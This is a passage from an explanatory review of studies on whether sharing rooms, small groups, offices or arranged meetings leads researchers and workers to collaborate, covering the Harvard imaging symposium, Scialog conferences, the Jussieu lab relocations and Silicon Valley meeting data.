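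The closest the Harvard experiment came to chance encounters was a 15-minute break, when people from all four rooms mixed over refreshments. Boudreau and colleagues found that neither attending on the same night nor having neighbouring posters had a significant effect on joint applications. But there were so few joint applications that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of either.

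Lane and colleagues suggest that conferences have an advantage over hallways because they focus conversations on a topic. That is plausible, but their study included no hallway conversations to compare with the poster sessions.

### Partners from the same specialty

The extra applications came almost entirely from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages Boudreau and colleagues published.

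| Pairs | Applied together, same room | Applied together, different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

Sharing a room more than tripled the rate for people in the same area but made no difference for people in different areas. Boudreau and colleagues describe the change as a rise from 0.35% to 0.94%, but their regression puts the increase itself at 0.95 percentage points, which agrees with the counts.

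This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such an evening to bring fields together. It also fits a little awkwardly with the theory of search costs. Two neurologists in the same hospital system should find each other fairly easily, so one might expect an event that lowers search costs to help them least. Boudreau and colleagues offer several explanations. Even people in the same specialty may not have known what the others wanted to work on next. Their shared background could also have made it easier to turn a short conversation into a proposal. And changing specialty is difficult in medicine, so a good idea from another area may not be worth pursuing. The last two explanations have little to do with search, and making it easier for people to meet would change neither.

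The grants were for combining imaging with clinical knowledge, but sharing a room had no detectable extra effect on pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician.

Results for subgroups of 52 pairs need caution. *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012), the first draft of the study, also reported larger effects for previous co-authors and for pairs that included a woman. Neither finding was clear in the version published five years later, though the finding about clinical areas appears in both versions.

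Italy arranges much longer contact by drawing researchers at random to serve together on national evaluation committees. *Connections in academia*, a study presented at seminars but not yet circulated, reports that pairs from the same committee were 44% more likely to collaborate over the following eight years. Researchers who met this way showed no preference for collaborators of their own sex, although collaboration in general is divided by sex. The difficulty of finding collaborators may therefore explain some kinds of homophily, such as homophily by sex, better than it explains the Harvard pairs' attachment to their own specialties.

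### Six years of papers

Lane and colleagues traced what the participants published from 2013 to 2018. They left out 2012 to exclude work already under way. About a quarter of the electronic badges had failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs who had attended on the same night.

Across all these pairs, sharing a room had no detectable effect on joint papers, citations or the movement of subject keywords from one scientist to the other. Differences appeared only when Lane and colleagues divided the pairs by how much they had in common, measured by clinical field and by shared keywords. The two measures can give different results, since a neurologist and a psychologist work in different fields but may both study sleep.

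This table gives the estimated change per pair over six years, by clinical field. The estimates for talking are scaled up from those for sharing a room.

| Clinical fields | Share of pairs | Joint papers, sharing a room | Joint papers, talking | Citations, sharing a room | Citations, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 85.5% | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Partial overlap | 1.9% | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +3.5 |
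| Same field | 12.6% | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −3.1 |

The best-known result is the estimate of 1.2 extra joint papers for pairs who talked and whose fields partly overlapped. It is also one of the weakest, because its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6. A pair's fields could partly overlap only if at least one member had described a problem spanning two clinical areas, such as neurology and endocrinology, and only about 4% of the descriptions did. The group therefore contains about 300 pairs, each including at least one of perhaps 13 people. About 80 of those pairs shared a room, and at 0.2 extra papers per pair, the total gain is about 16 papers.

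One busy pair could write 16 papers in six years, and some of the Harvard pairs were very productive. The average pair wrote 0.03 joint papers, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely pairs varied, was 1.0. This would happen if about 15 pairs had written some 30 papers each and the rest had written none. Because so few pairs wrote so much of the output, the results depend heavily on where the random assignment put them. Lane and colleagues report that their results hold after adjusting for the characteristics of each pair, which is some reassurance. However, their 2019 draft used the same 15,817 pairs and concluded that similarity had no direct effect on joint papers.

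The fall in citations between people in the same field is statistically clearer, but the estimate for talking is too large to be true. Pairs in the same field who did not talk cited each other 0.87 times on average, so a loss of 3.1 citations from talking would leave −2.2. The estimated loss of 0.4 citations from sharing a room is possible. Lane and colleagues write in their abstract that same-field pairs cited each other "between three and seven times less", but those numbers are differences in the count of citations and don't mean that the rate fell to a third or a seventh.

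The keyword result rests on more data, because about a third of all pairs shared a moderate number of keywords (three to eleven). In these pairs, talking raised the share of later keywords passed between partners from 4.1% to 7.7%. The gain is about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one paper lists. Pairs with more keywords in common gained only 0.2 percentage points, and pairs with fewer had no detectable gain. Lane and colleagues call this pattern an inverted U, because the gain rises with similarity and then falls.

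They had predicted an inverted U for each of two measures of similarity, shared keywords and shared clinical fields, and each of two outcomes, the transfer of keywords and joint papers. It appeared in two of the four cases, for the effect of shared keywords on the transfer of keywords and of shared clinical fields on joint papers. In the other two, similarity did not matter. The evidence therefore only partly supports the theory that moderate overlap is best.

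### Absorption and competition

To explain the inverted U, Lane and colleagues argue that people absorb new ideas by connecting them to what they already know. A specialist in ageing and a specialist in sleep may be well placed to exchange ideas, because each knows something the other could use and both can follow the conversation.

Absorption can explain why very similar pairs, who have little to teach each other, gain nothing from talking, but not why they would cite each other less than if they had never met. To explain that, Lane and colleagues turn to competition for discoveries, money and recognition. A researcher who sees a rival's unpublished work on a nearby poster may avoid the topic, or may not cite the rival if that work makes their own look redundant. The first response could keep two laboratories from doing the same work, while the second withholds credit. Publication records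 don't show which response occurred, and nobody asked the participants.

Same-room pairs shifted towards the symposium's subject, imaging. They published in imaging journals more often than other pairs (21% against 6%). Among pairs from different or partly overlapping fields, 42.6% of the papers that same-room pairs cited from each other mentioned imaging technologies in their titles, against 31.3% for pairs in different rooms. The evening may have given researchers from different fields new work to cite, and shown those in the same field who their rivals were.

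Competition is probably not the rule everywhere. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* reports the opposite result, with scientists citing each other more after serving together on grant panels. Panel members were judging other people's proposals and often met repeatedly, while everyone in a Harvard room was seeking the same grants. Lane and colleagues warn that the life sciences are unusually competitive. An event where people are not competing for the same funding might not produce the same rivalry.

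### Whether the two studies conflict

Boudreau and colleagues found that sharing a room helped people in the same clinical area to apply for grants together, but Lane and colleagues found that it reduced joint papers between such people. The two studies had largely the same participants and used the same measure of their fields, so the results look contradictory.

Lane and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing to the time involved. With a deadline five weeks away, people turn to partners whose methods and language they already understand. Over six years, they can build a working relationship with someone whose expertise differs from theirs, so common ground matters less. The outcomes also differ, because a grant application proposes work that a paper reports once it is finished.

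Another of their findings complicates this account. People in the same field who applied for a grant together went on to write about 3.7 more joint papers than same-field pairs who did not. Sharing a room therefore created more of the pairs who publish together most, yet it seems to have lowered the total number of joint papers by same-field pairs. Both can be true only if the many same-field pairs who did not apply together lost more papers in total than the few who applied gained. Rivalry could explain this, but so could chance, since the estimated loss from sharing a room is 0.13 papers per pair, with a standard error of 0.08.

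The difference in time could reasonably explain the conflict between the two studies, if there is one. Neither study gives an organiser good reason to keep people from the same field apart, and only the grant application results give much reason to seat them together. The findings agree more clearly about people from unrelated fields. Pairs from unrelated clinical fields made up over four-fifths of the total, and sharing a room had no measurable effect on their grant applications or joint papers. Similarly, computer scientists learned almost nothing from talks they had not sought out on topics far from their own work.

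## Assigned small groups and free mingling at conferences

The Harvard organisers used a lottery to decide who would share a room. More often, organisers either choose the groups themselves, so that people sit beside strangers who might be useful to them, or let everyone mingle freely. Researchers have studied assigned groups at a series of American science conferences, and free mingling at a business party and two conferences in Cologne.

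### How Scialog picks its groups

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a nonprofit funder, runs three-day conferences called Scialogs to start new collaborations. Each brings together about 50 early-career scientists, known as fellows, and about ten senior scientists who guide the discussions. Fellows spend part of the meeting in topical discussions of about a dozen people and part in half-hour sessions of three or four. At the end they form teams of two to four and write proposals for seed funding. A conference typically produces 20 to 35 proposals, and RCSA funds five to eight of them.

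Before they arrive, participants say how well they know each of the others: not at all, by their research, from a real discussion about research, or as a collaborator. They also rate possible discussion topics on a scale that runs from "No way" and "Might nap" up to "Really into it". A computer program then searches for good groupings by simulated annealing, which means making many small random swaps and mostly keeping those that improve the result. The topical discussions are made up mostly of people keen on the topic. The small groups mix disciplines and methods, nearly everyone in them is unfamiliar with the others' research, and no two fellows are in the same small group twice. The organisers choose from several of the best plans.

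Scialog fellows who have already worked together may not apply together, so the small groups are arranged meetings between people who need to find a new partner by the end of the week.

### What half an hour in a small group did

Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of social interaction*, studied the first conference in each of four Scialog series, held between 2015 and 2018 on subjects from astrophysics to cell chemistry. Together, the conferences had 254 participants and 4,897 possible pairs of fellows. At each conference, between 3.5% and 6.3% of the pairs ended up on the same proposal.

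The researchers knew who had sat in which session, but not who had spoken to whom. They therefore gave each pair a score for every session they shared:

effective interaction = 2*T* / *N*

Here *T* is the length of the session and *N* is the number of people in it. Half an hour in a group of four counts as 2 × 30 ÷ 4 = 15 minutes, and 75 minutes in a group of twelve counts as 12.5. The formula assumes that everyone speaks for the same amount of time, which is true of few groups.

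Effective interaction was 63% higher for pairs who wrote a proposal together than for pairs who did not. The difference was only about seven and a half minutes, which two people would gain by spending another 15 minutes in a group of four.

Part of this gap could come from how RCSA builds the groups, since people interested in the same topic sit in the same discussions and might have teamed up anyway. To account for this, the researchers examined alternative schedules that the organisers of one conference could have used. *Catalyzing collaborations*, an earlier version of the study, describes how they combined the 50 best plans for the topical discussions with the 50 best for the small groups, which gave 2,500 possible schedules. For each schedule, they calculated how much contact the pairs who did team up would have had.

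Those pairs had more contact under the real schedule than they would have had under over 99% of the alternatives. If contact made no difference, the amounts should have been about the same. The only exceptions were alternative schedules with exactly the same small groups as the real conference, so the small groups seem to have mattered far more than the topical discussions.

The statistical test for this comparison gives odds of less than one in 100,000 that chance produced the result. That figure overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 2,500 schedules as independent when they contain only 50 sets of small groups. A set picked at random from those 50 would have come out on top about one time in fifty. This is still respectable evidence, but it comes from a single conference whose organisers made the final choice by judgement rather than at random.

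To estimate the size of the effect, Zajdela and colleagues looked only at 984 pairs in which neither person knew the other's research. The chance of joining the same team was 0.15 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.21) for pairs who shared a small group, and 0.017 (0.0085 to 0.028) for pairs who did not share one but would have under at least one of the alternative schedules. Sharing a small group therefore multiplied the chance by 8.7. The intervals are wide but do not overlap.

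Northwestern University's press article *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022) describes this as an eightfold advantage for participants who joined small-group discussions over those who did not. But small groups were a standard part of the programme for fellows, so the comparison is between pairs who happened to share a group and pairs who did not.

### Why the effect is so large

The gain of 13 percentage points is about a hundred times the gain from sharing a room at Harvard. Every two people in a group of four can have a real conversation, which isn't possible in a room of 30 or 40. The Harvard researchers also had five weeks to find a partner anywhere in a large university system, while Scialog fellows had to choose from people in the building they had not worked with before.

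At the in-person Scialogs that RCSA later analysed, 88% of participants submitted a proposal. Because the rules barred teaming up with old partners, nearly everyone would have left with a new partner whatever the seating plan, and the small groups mainly influenced which partner. Small groups are therefore useful to an organiser who wants particular fields to meet, but one who wants more collaboration overall may get more of it from the grants and the ban on old partners, which the study did not vary.

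Assigned groups also seem to matter less where people already know each other. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average familiarity between two participants was 2.1 at the astrophysics conference and less than 1 at each of the other three. The astrophysics conference was also the only one where the difference in interaction between pairs who collaborated and pairs who didn't could easily have been due to chance. There, how well people had known each other beforehand predicted the teams better than their interaction did.

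The outcome measured here is a proposal written at the event for money offered there. RCSA funded only 25 of the 109 proposals, so many of the teams will never do the work they proposed. *Catalyzing collaborations* reports in a footnote that neither interaction nor earlier familiarity had a significant effect on which proposals won. With so few winners, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it found no sign that more contact produced better ideas. Daniel Abrams, who led the research, told Northwestern's engineering school that organisers' choices may affect science for years (*Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World*, Northwestern Engineering, 2025). Later papers would test that better than proposals do, and RCSA has kept records of those papers too.

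### A model of meeting and forgetting

Zajdela and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how contact turns into collaboration. They borrowed the idea from chemistry, where a catalyst makes it easier for molecules that collide to react. In the simplest version, the chance *P* that two people will team up grows while they are in contact and shrinks while they are apart:

dP/dt = S(I/Imax)(1 − P) − W·P(1 − I/Imax)

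The left side is how fast *P* changes. *I* is the intensity of contact at that moment, and Imax is the greatest possible intensity, as in a one-on-one conversation. *S* sets how fast contact raises the chance, and *W* sets how fast separation lowers it.

Suppose that *S* is 0.5 and *W* is 1, the values used in the paper for illustration, and that two strangers start at *P* = 0. During full contact *I* equals Imax, so the second term disappears and the equation becomes dP/dt = 0.5(1 − P). After one unit of time,

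P = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

Then the two people part. *I* is now 0, the first term disappears, and dP/dt = −P. After one unit of time apart,

P = 0.39 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.14

A second unit apart brings the chance down to 0.05.

For a group of *N* people, the model sets I/Imax at 2/*N*, which is 0.5 for a group of four and about 0.17 for a group of twelve. If a session went on forever, *P* would settle at the level where growth and decay cancel out. With the same *S* and *W*, that level is 0.33 for the group of four and 0.09 for the group of twelve. A longer session therefore cannot make up for a larger group in this model, although the simpler score of 2*T*/*N* is the same for 45 minutes among twelve people as for 15 minutes among four.

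In the simple model, *P* falls back to zero if two people stay apart for long enough, so a good conversation on the first morning of a three-day conference would have almost no effect by the time teams formed. To correct this, Zajdela and colleagues added a memory threshold. In the revised model, *P* has two resting levels when people are apart, a low one for pairs who made little impression on each other and a higher one for pairs who remember each other as possible partners. The threshold lies halfway between the two levels.

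In the paper's illustration, the resting levels are 0.1 and 0.6, which puts the threshold at 0.35. A pair who leave a session at 0.34 drift back to 0.1, while a pair who leave at 0.36 climb to 0.6 and stay there. Contact lowers the threshold, and contact above a critical intensity removes it, so even complete strangers start to climb. If this is right, half an hour in a group of four can have a lasting effect even if a much longer time in a crowd has none.

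The model with memory fitted the data from all four conferences better than seven simpler models, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. At the astrophysics meeting, it only narrowly beat a straight line based on how well people knew each other beforehand. Its predictions matched 84 of 85 data points within the margin of error, but the researchers had tuned its parameters to each conference separately, so this did not test whether it could predict new data. They also did not test the threshold against RCSA's records of who knew whom after each conference. The evidence for small groups is considerably stronger than the evidence for a threshold, and does not depend on a threshold existing.

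### Scialog on a screen

The pandemic moved Scialogs online in the autumn of 2020. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), by the same research group, compared five virtual meetings with four in-person ones, with 573 participants in all. Zajdela said in Advanced Science News' *Computer model determines how conferences can be primed for collaboration* that the group had expected virtual meetings to be worse at forming collaborations. The virtual meetings were about as good.

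Assigned contact had a larger effect on who teamed up online than in person, where informal contact played a larger role. In RCSA's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025), Richard Wiener, who led the creation of Scialog, suggests that online participants relied more on the sessions to form teams because they had few chances to meet outside them. This is indirect evidence for chance encounters, because it suggests that some in-person teams began over a meal.

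The virtual meetings were only about half as good at helping participants get to know many of the others. RCSA tried to replace the missing social time with an online "happy hour", with mixed success. People were tired after a day of video calls and had other things to do.

Besides being online, the virtual meetings lasted two days instead of three, gave participants an extra week to write their proposals, and took place during a pandemic. Any of these differences could have widened or narrowed the gap between the share of participants who submitted a proposal online (80%) and in person (88%). Zajdela also suggests, as a possibility rather than a finding, that virtual meetings make people less likely to team up with others like themselves, since people have the most freedom to choose their company during informal contact.

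The researchers also examined more than 250,000 pairs of speakers at the March Meetings of the American Physical Society, which draw about 10,000 people. Virtual and in-person March Meetings led to new collaborations at similar rates, and Scialogs were much more effective than either. Size is one likely reason, but the meetings also differ in purpose, because people at a Scialog can win a grant with someone they just met and people at a March Meeting can't. Bennett and Xiao (2026), in *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design*, describe an attempt to form teams at an event larger than a Scialog, a three-day hybrid conference on computer models of patients' bodies with over 200 participants. More than ten interdisciplinary teams formed, but without a comparison group, we don't know how many would have formed without the structured activities.

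Since returning to in-person meetings in 2022, RCSA has told fellows in advance who will be in their small groups. Fellows still do not choose their groups, but they look each other up and arrive with possible projects in mind. Andrew Feig, one of the programme directors, believes this makes collaboration more likely. The change is easy to copy, but the published comparisons do not isolate its effect.

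Some conferences try to combine the benefits of in-person and online meetings by linking several local gatherings online. *MEEhubs2024* describes one such conference in microbial ecology and evolution, where virtual attendees reported fewer formal scientific discussions than people who went to a local hub. But some hub attendees already knew many of the others there, which limited the new contacts they could make.

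### Old friends at a business mixer

Guests at a party can know that many strangers are present and still not meet them. Ingram and Morris (2007) studied this in *Do people mix at mixers?* by holding a Friday evening party for students on Columbia University's Executive MBA programme, a business degree for working managers. For 80 minutes, 92 of them ate, drank and talked to whomever they wanted in a room with no chairs. Each guest wore an electronic tag that recorded an encounter when two people repeatedly faced each other within eight feet over at least a minute. In a survey a week earlier, the guests had said which of the others they liked, disliked or did not know.

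Just before the party, 95% of guests chose some form of meeting new people as their most important goal, while 5% chose building on existing relationships. The average guest then had 14 encounters, about half of them with friends, although friends made up only about a third of those present. This table compares those averages with what would be expected if guests had met at random.

| | Friends | Everyone else |
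|---|---|---|
| Present at the party | 30 | 61 |
| Met, if encounters were random | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Actually met | 7 | 7 |
| Share of those present whom the guest met | 23% | 11% |

Guests were about twice as likely to meet any given friend as any given non-friend. After adjusting for other influences, Ingram and Morris found that liking someone beforehand raised the chance of an encounter by 99%, and liking them strongly raised it by 223%. Even so, the average guest made only two or three fewer new acquaintances because of this preference for friends.

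Guests' other conversations also affected whom they met. If two guests were both in conversation with the same third person, their chance of meeting rose by about 400%. Much of this must be because they were standing next to each other, but introductions and politeness probably contributed. Each person both had talked to earlier in the evening added a further 8%. The model's estimates also imply that guests were about 60% more likely to approach somebody whose group included a person they liked, and about twice as likely if they liked that person strongly, so friends often led them to strangers.

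Although guests were free to choose their company, on average they were as likely to meet people of a different sex, race, type of job or educational background as people who shared theirs. Early in the evening, however, they tended to meet others of the same sex, and this wore off as they met more people. Alcohol may have helped, but drinking could not be measured because the bartender refused to keep his tag on. Men were more likely to meet other men of their own race, and guests more readily joined a group if it included somebody of their race. Three-quarters of the guests were white, so the findings on race depend heavily on the remaining guests, about 23 people.

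The lack of homophily is surprising because the guests' existing friendships showed it on every characteristic Ingram and Morris examined. They suggest that people befriend others like themselves largely because schools, jobs and families bring similar people together, and that similarity may matter more in a lasting friendship than in a chat over drinks. If so, a mixed guest list can produce mixed conversations without a seating plan, though not necessarily mixed friendships or collaborations.

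Free mingling at the party was about as quick a way to meet people as a Scialog small group. Seven new people in 80 minutes is about five an hour, while a Scialog group introduces each fellow to two or three strangers in half an hour, or four to six an hour. However, an encounter at the party could be as short as a minute. Scialog groups give organisers control over which strangers meet, and give those strangers enough time and a good reason to discuss working together. They also include people who would otherwise have spent the evening with friends.

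The party was a single event for people on the same degree programme, and the tags gave guests something to joke about when they approached a stranger. Ingram and Morris did not track what became of the encounters, but they spoke to two guests long afterwards. One had become good friends with somebody he met that evening, and the two guests' other new contacts had mostly come to nothing. Ingram and Morris advise people who want to meet strangers to leave their friends at home, which fits the data, since the guests with the fewest friends in the room met the most new people.

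### Sensors at two conferences in Cologne

Scientists at a conference have more professional reasons to talk to each other than managers at a party, and more days to do it. For *Building connections*, Génois, Zens and colleagues (2019) gave sensors to participants at two conferences on computational social science. They collected usable records from 138 people at a two-day symposium in 2016 and 262 people at a three-day conference in 2017. Every 20 seconds, the sensors registered a contact between any two people facing each other within about a metre and a half.

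At the symposium, 79% of possible pairs of participants were in contact at some point, and the average participant came face to face with about 110 people. At the larger conference, the figures were 51% and about 130. Both venues were crowded, and many of these contacts must have been people passing in a doorway or queuing for coffee, so the results are much less selective than those from the business party.

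Professors had fewer contacts than other participants at both conferences and spent less time with each one, though they were present for as long as everyone else. Génois and colleagues suggest that younger researchers work harder at meeting people because they need jobs and reputations, which professors already have, but the sensor data aren't enough to confirm this explanation. People also mostly talked to others at their own career stage, so junior participants may have trouble meeting senior researchers by chance. Scialog avoids this problem by putting one or two senior scientists in every topical discussion.

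Disciplines mixed fairly well, though not evenly. Physicists talked a lot to both social scientists and computer scientists, but those two groups talked to each other less than average. Computational social science attracts people who want to work across disciplines, so a conference in an older field might show more separation. Neither men nor women showed a consistent tendency to keep to their own sex.

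At both conferences, people tended to talk to others who shared their language or country, although the tendency was often too weak to rule out chance. Compatriots may find conversation easier, or they may have already known each other. Génois and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not ask participants whom they knew before the conference. This missing information also affects their other results, and the business party suggests that the problem is serious.

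Contacts changed a good deal from day to day. At the symposium, 46% of the pairs who were in contact on the first day were in contact again on the second. At the larger conference, 39% were, and only 19% of the second day's pairs met again on the third. Pairs who had spent longer together were more likely to meet again. Génois and colleagues interpret this as exploration followed by filtering, in which people sample widely and then return to those they found worthwhile. That is plausible, but some contacts were lost because people left. Many pairs would also meet twice by accident in a building where four out of five pairs come face to face within two days.

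### Uses of meeting people again

Counting new acquaintances misses the value of contact with people one already knows. In an article from Columbia Business School, Morris points out that relationships have to be maintained, and that mixers are good for turning acquaintances into friends. In *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic*, a physicist who studies gravitational waves reports being able to arrange a new collaboration in ten minutes by going round a group of people at a meeting. The physicist said people's reactions made it obvious who was interested and how much work they were likely to put in, whereas an enthusiastic email meant very little.

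That physicist was using informal contact to make it easier to judge possible partners. In a small group of strangers, a participant can do this only with the two or three others in the group. These recollections come from people who value meetings, and they leave out the conversations that led nowhere. But they describe a use of free time that would hardly show up in Scialog's published results, because its rules exclude any team that includes two people who have already worked together.

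## Moved offices, shared buildings and arranged meetings at work

People at a conference have a few days to meet, while colleagues can work on the same corridor for years, and their employer can also tell them to talk to each other. Economists have studied both shared offices and arranged meetings, and in several cases they kept collecting data after the contact ended.

### Laboratories that changed neighbours

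Universities tend to put related laboratories close together, so neighbours who collaborate might have worked together even if they had been far apart. Asbestos removal disrupted this arrangement at Jussieu, a science campus in Paris. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risk, and a separate public body then cleared the campus in five waves of moves over 17 years. Laboratories often had to move at short notice and had little say in where they went.

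Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, identified each laboratory's building in each year and matched this to 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs. Catalini compared each pair before and after its move, using the other pairs to account for campus-wide changes. De Leon and McQuillin applied the same method, difference-in-differences, to the cancelled conference.

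In an average year, 0.4% of pairs published together. Moving into the same building raised a pair's chance of publishing together by 1.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.5. Catalini describes this as an increase of 3.5 times, which is roughly 1.46 divided by the average for all pairs. Across 383 pairs, the increase amounts to five or six extra collaborating pairs a year.

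The increase took at least two years to appear, so a survey six months after the move would have missed it. The timing also supports the study's conclusion, because laboratories that had lobbied to be placed beside an existing partner would have been collaborating more before they moved.

A simpler comparison, between laboratories in the same building and other pairs, fits less well. Before the moves, laboratories that shared a building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate. During the moves, they were only 14% more likely to, a difference that could be due to chance. The two-year delay may explain part of the drop, since many of the neighbours were new. Much of the original gap probably arose because planners had put likely partners together.

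New neighbours also seem to have displaced other partners. While a laboratory was away from its original building, the share of its papers' campus affiliations from laboratories in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share from laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. Researchers made up the difference by working more within their own laboratories.

### What neighbours wrote, and what happened when they parted

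Catalini also measured how similar two laboratories' reference lists were, leaving out their joint papers. Five or more years after a pair became neighbours, their lists were 20% more similar. The lists of laboratories that the moves had separated gradually became less similar.

The quality of joint work also changed. The table covers pairs that published together in a given year and sorts their papers into quarters by how often other researchers cited them. It gives the change in papers per year, with standard errors in brackets.

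| Papers, by citations | After moving together | After moving apart |
|---|---|---|
| Least cited quarter | +0.21 (0.22) | −0.12 (0.26) |
| Second quarter | −0.07 (0.21) | −0.22 (0.22) |
| Third quarter | −0.39 (0.20) | +0.37 (0.35) |
| Most cited quarter | +0.43 (0.17) | −0.34 (0.17) |

Catalini had predicted more little-cited papers and more highly cited ones, because laboratories that can meet easily can try marginal ideas together and also put more effort into good ones. The results support the prediction about highly cited papers. The increase in little-cited papers could easily be due to chance, though unpublished failures would not appear in the data.

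Separation had no clear effect on whether two laboratories collaborated. Catalini concludes that proximity mainly helps people find each other, and that those who have already met can continue at a distance. That is plausible, but in one model he estimates that joint papers fell by about 36% after separation. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so a considerable loss is possible. Many of these pairs had also worked in related fields in the same building before the moves began, so they are a poor guide to how well two strangers would maintain a connection after sharing an office for a few months.

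The moves were not randomly assigned, and Catalini could not observe conversations. Sharing a building makes it easier both to bump into someone and to arrange a meeting with them, and his results combine the two effects.

### Twenty metres in a start-up building

Catalini's main analysis located the Jussieu laboratories only by building, because information on floors was incomplete. Where he knew the floor, the effects were about twice as large for laboratories that shared a floor as well as a building. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) used floor plans to study 251 start-ups that rented offices between 2014 and 2017 in one of the largest technology co-working buildings in the United States. As rooms became free, the managers filled them from a waiting list. Start-ups with nearby offices were no more alike in industry or type of customer than those farther apart,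 which suggests that the companies had not chosen offices near similar companies.

To trace what neighbours learned from each other, Roche and colleagues used a database of the software behind each company's website, such as tools for tracking visitors or logging errors. They counted a tool as passing between two start-ups if one adopted it when the other was already using it. This happened at least once in 53% of pairs. Much of that figure must be coincidence, because many start-ups use the same popular tools.

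Having offices within a 20-metre walk of each other raised the figure by 2.2 percentage points. Beyond 20 metres, being on the same floor made no difference. But NBER's summary of the research, *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, reports that start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart also influenced each other, by over 4 points, if the route between them passed through a kitchen or other common area.

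These effects are small. The average start-up had 11 others within 20 metres, and 11 × 2.2% is about 0.24, so roughly one start-up in four would have adopted a tool from one more neighbour than it otherwise would. Proximity made a difference only for kinds of software with many competing products, presumably because a company could compare a few options without a neighbour's advice.

Proximity helped most when the two companies differed in their products, customers and existing software. It added about 4.3 points for these pairs and 1.4 for the rest. The pattern at Jussieu was similar. Sharing a building raised collaboration by 1.8 points for laboratories with few keywords in common and by 0.6 points for the others, but that gap is smaller than its margin of error, so the start-ups are the better evidence. Both results differ from those of Boudreau and colleagues and of Teplitskiy and colleagues,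 who found that short contact did little for people in distant fields. Time could explain the difference, since neighbours have months to work out what they could use from each other. The kind of knowledge could also explain it, since adopting a tool takes much less shared background than writing a grant application.

About 250 people came to the building's weekly Friday lunch, and staff recorded the order in which they arrived. Near neighbours were more likely to arrive within five places of each other in the queue, so some had probably walked over together. For each lunch that two start-ups both attended, the chance that one adopted a tool from the other was about 4 percentage points higher, or about 8 points higher if they were dissimilar. People chose whether to go to lunch, so these figures do not prove that the lunches caused the adoptions. Dissimilar companies were also less likely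 to attend the same lunches, although they seemed to have the most to gain.

### Crossing paths in Silicon Valley

People who work for different companies can also run into each other in a café or at a school gate. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone location data to estimate how often this happened among about 51,500 Silicon Valley workers, and compared it with how often their employers cited each other's inventions in patent applications.

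They divided the region into squares about 150 metres wide and counted a meeting whenever workers from two buildings each spent at least ten minutes in the same square during the same half-hour. Phones do not report their position all the time, so Atkin and colleagues divided the meetings they saw by the number they could have seen:

meeting probability = observed meetings ÷ potential meetings

Suppose the data include three workers from one company and two from another during a single half-hour. There are 3 × 2 = 6 potential meetings. If two workers from the first company are in the same square as one from the second, there are 2 × 1 = 2 observed meetings, and the probability is 2 ÷ 6, or one in three. The full measure adds up the observed and potential meetings over every half-hour before dividing. A square is about the size of a city block, so many of these "meetings" must have been between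 people who never saw each other.

Companies whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more, but that could simply be because engineers arrange to see people whose patents interest them. To get round this, Atkin and colleagues looked at the companies next door. People who work near Apple and people who work near Google may, for example, tend to live and go out in the same towns, so their paths would cross often whoever employed them. If the staff of two unrelated companies, one beside Apple and one beside Google, often turn up in the same places, Apple's and Google's own staff probably do too, for reasons unconnected with patents.

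Atkin and colleagues therefore used the neighbours' meetings to predict how often each pair of companies would meet, then examined how citations varied with the predicted meetings alone. They kept only neighbours within a kilometre whose industries had never cited each other and did little or no business together. They also dropped meetings within five kilometres of either company, in case the companies had chosen their offices, or a café had opened, with such meetings in mind. They estimated that a quarter fewer meetings would mean about 8% fewer citations.

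Some of those meetings could still have been planned, since a café halfway between two offices makes it easier to arrange a coffee. Atkin and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the neighbours' meetings into those between nine and six on working days and those at other times. Business meetings should depend much more on where people go during the working day than on which parks and supermarkets they use at weekends. If planned meetings were influencing the estimate, and were more or less productive than chance ones, the two groups should produce different estimates.

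They found no significant difference. They argue that either planned and chance meetings are equally productive or the method picks up only chance meetings, so in both cases the estimate measures the value of chance meetings. The logic is sound, but a test can also miss a difference because its estimates are imprecise. The result is some of the best evidence that unplanned contact spreads technical knowledge, but it is indirect because nobody observed any conversations.

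Atkin and colleagues suspect that most of the useful chance encounters were between acquaintances, such as former coworkers who found themselves in the same queue. If so, a newcomer who knows nobody in the area would gain much less from such encounters.

### Sales staff told to ask for advice

In the experiments on arranged meetings, researchers gave people who could already have talked to each other a reason to do so. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) ran one in a sales company, reported in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*. They encouraged some workers to seek advice on sales techniques from a randomly chosen colleague in short, structured meetings. Other pairs had no meetings but earned a reward if their combined sales rose. A third group had both.

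| Treatment | Sales during the experiment | Sales afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Structured meetings | rose | stayed higher |
| Joint reward | rose | gain disappeared |
| Both | little better than meetings alone | little better than meetings alone |

The average gain from the meetings was over 15%, and Sandvik and colleagues could still detect an effect 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Learning could explain why the effect lasted, since a worker who has learned a better way to close a sale can keep using it, while one who tries harder for a bonus has no reason to continue once the bonus stops. Partners may also have kept talking after the experiment, which would also produce lasting gains.

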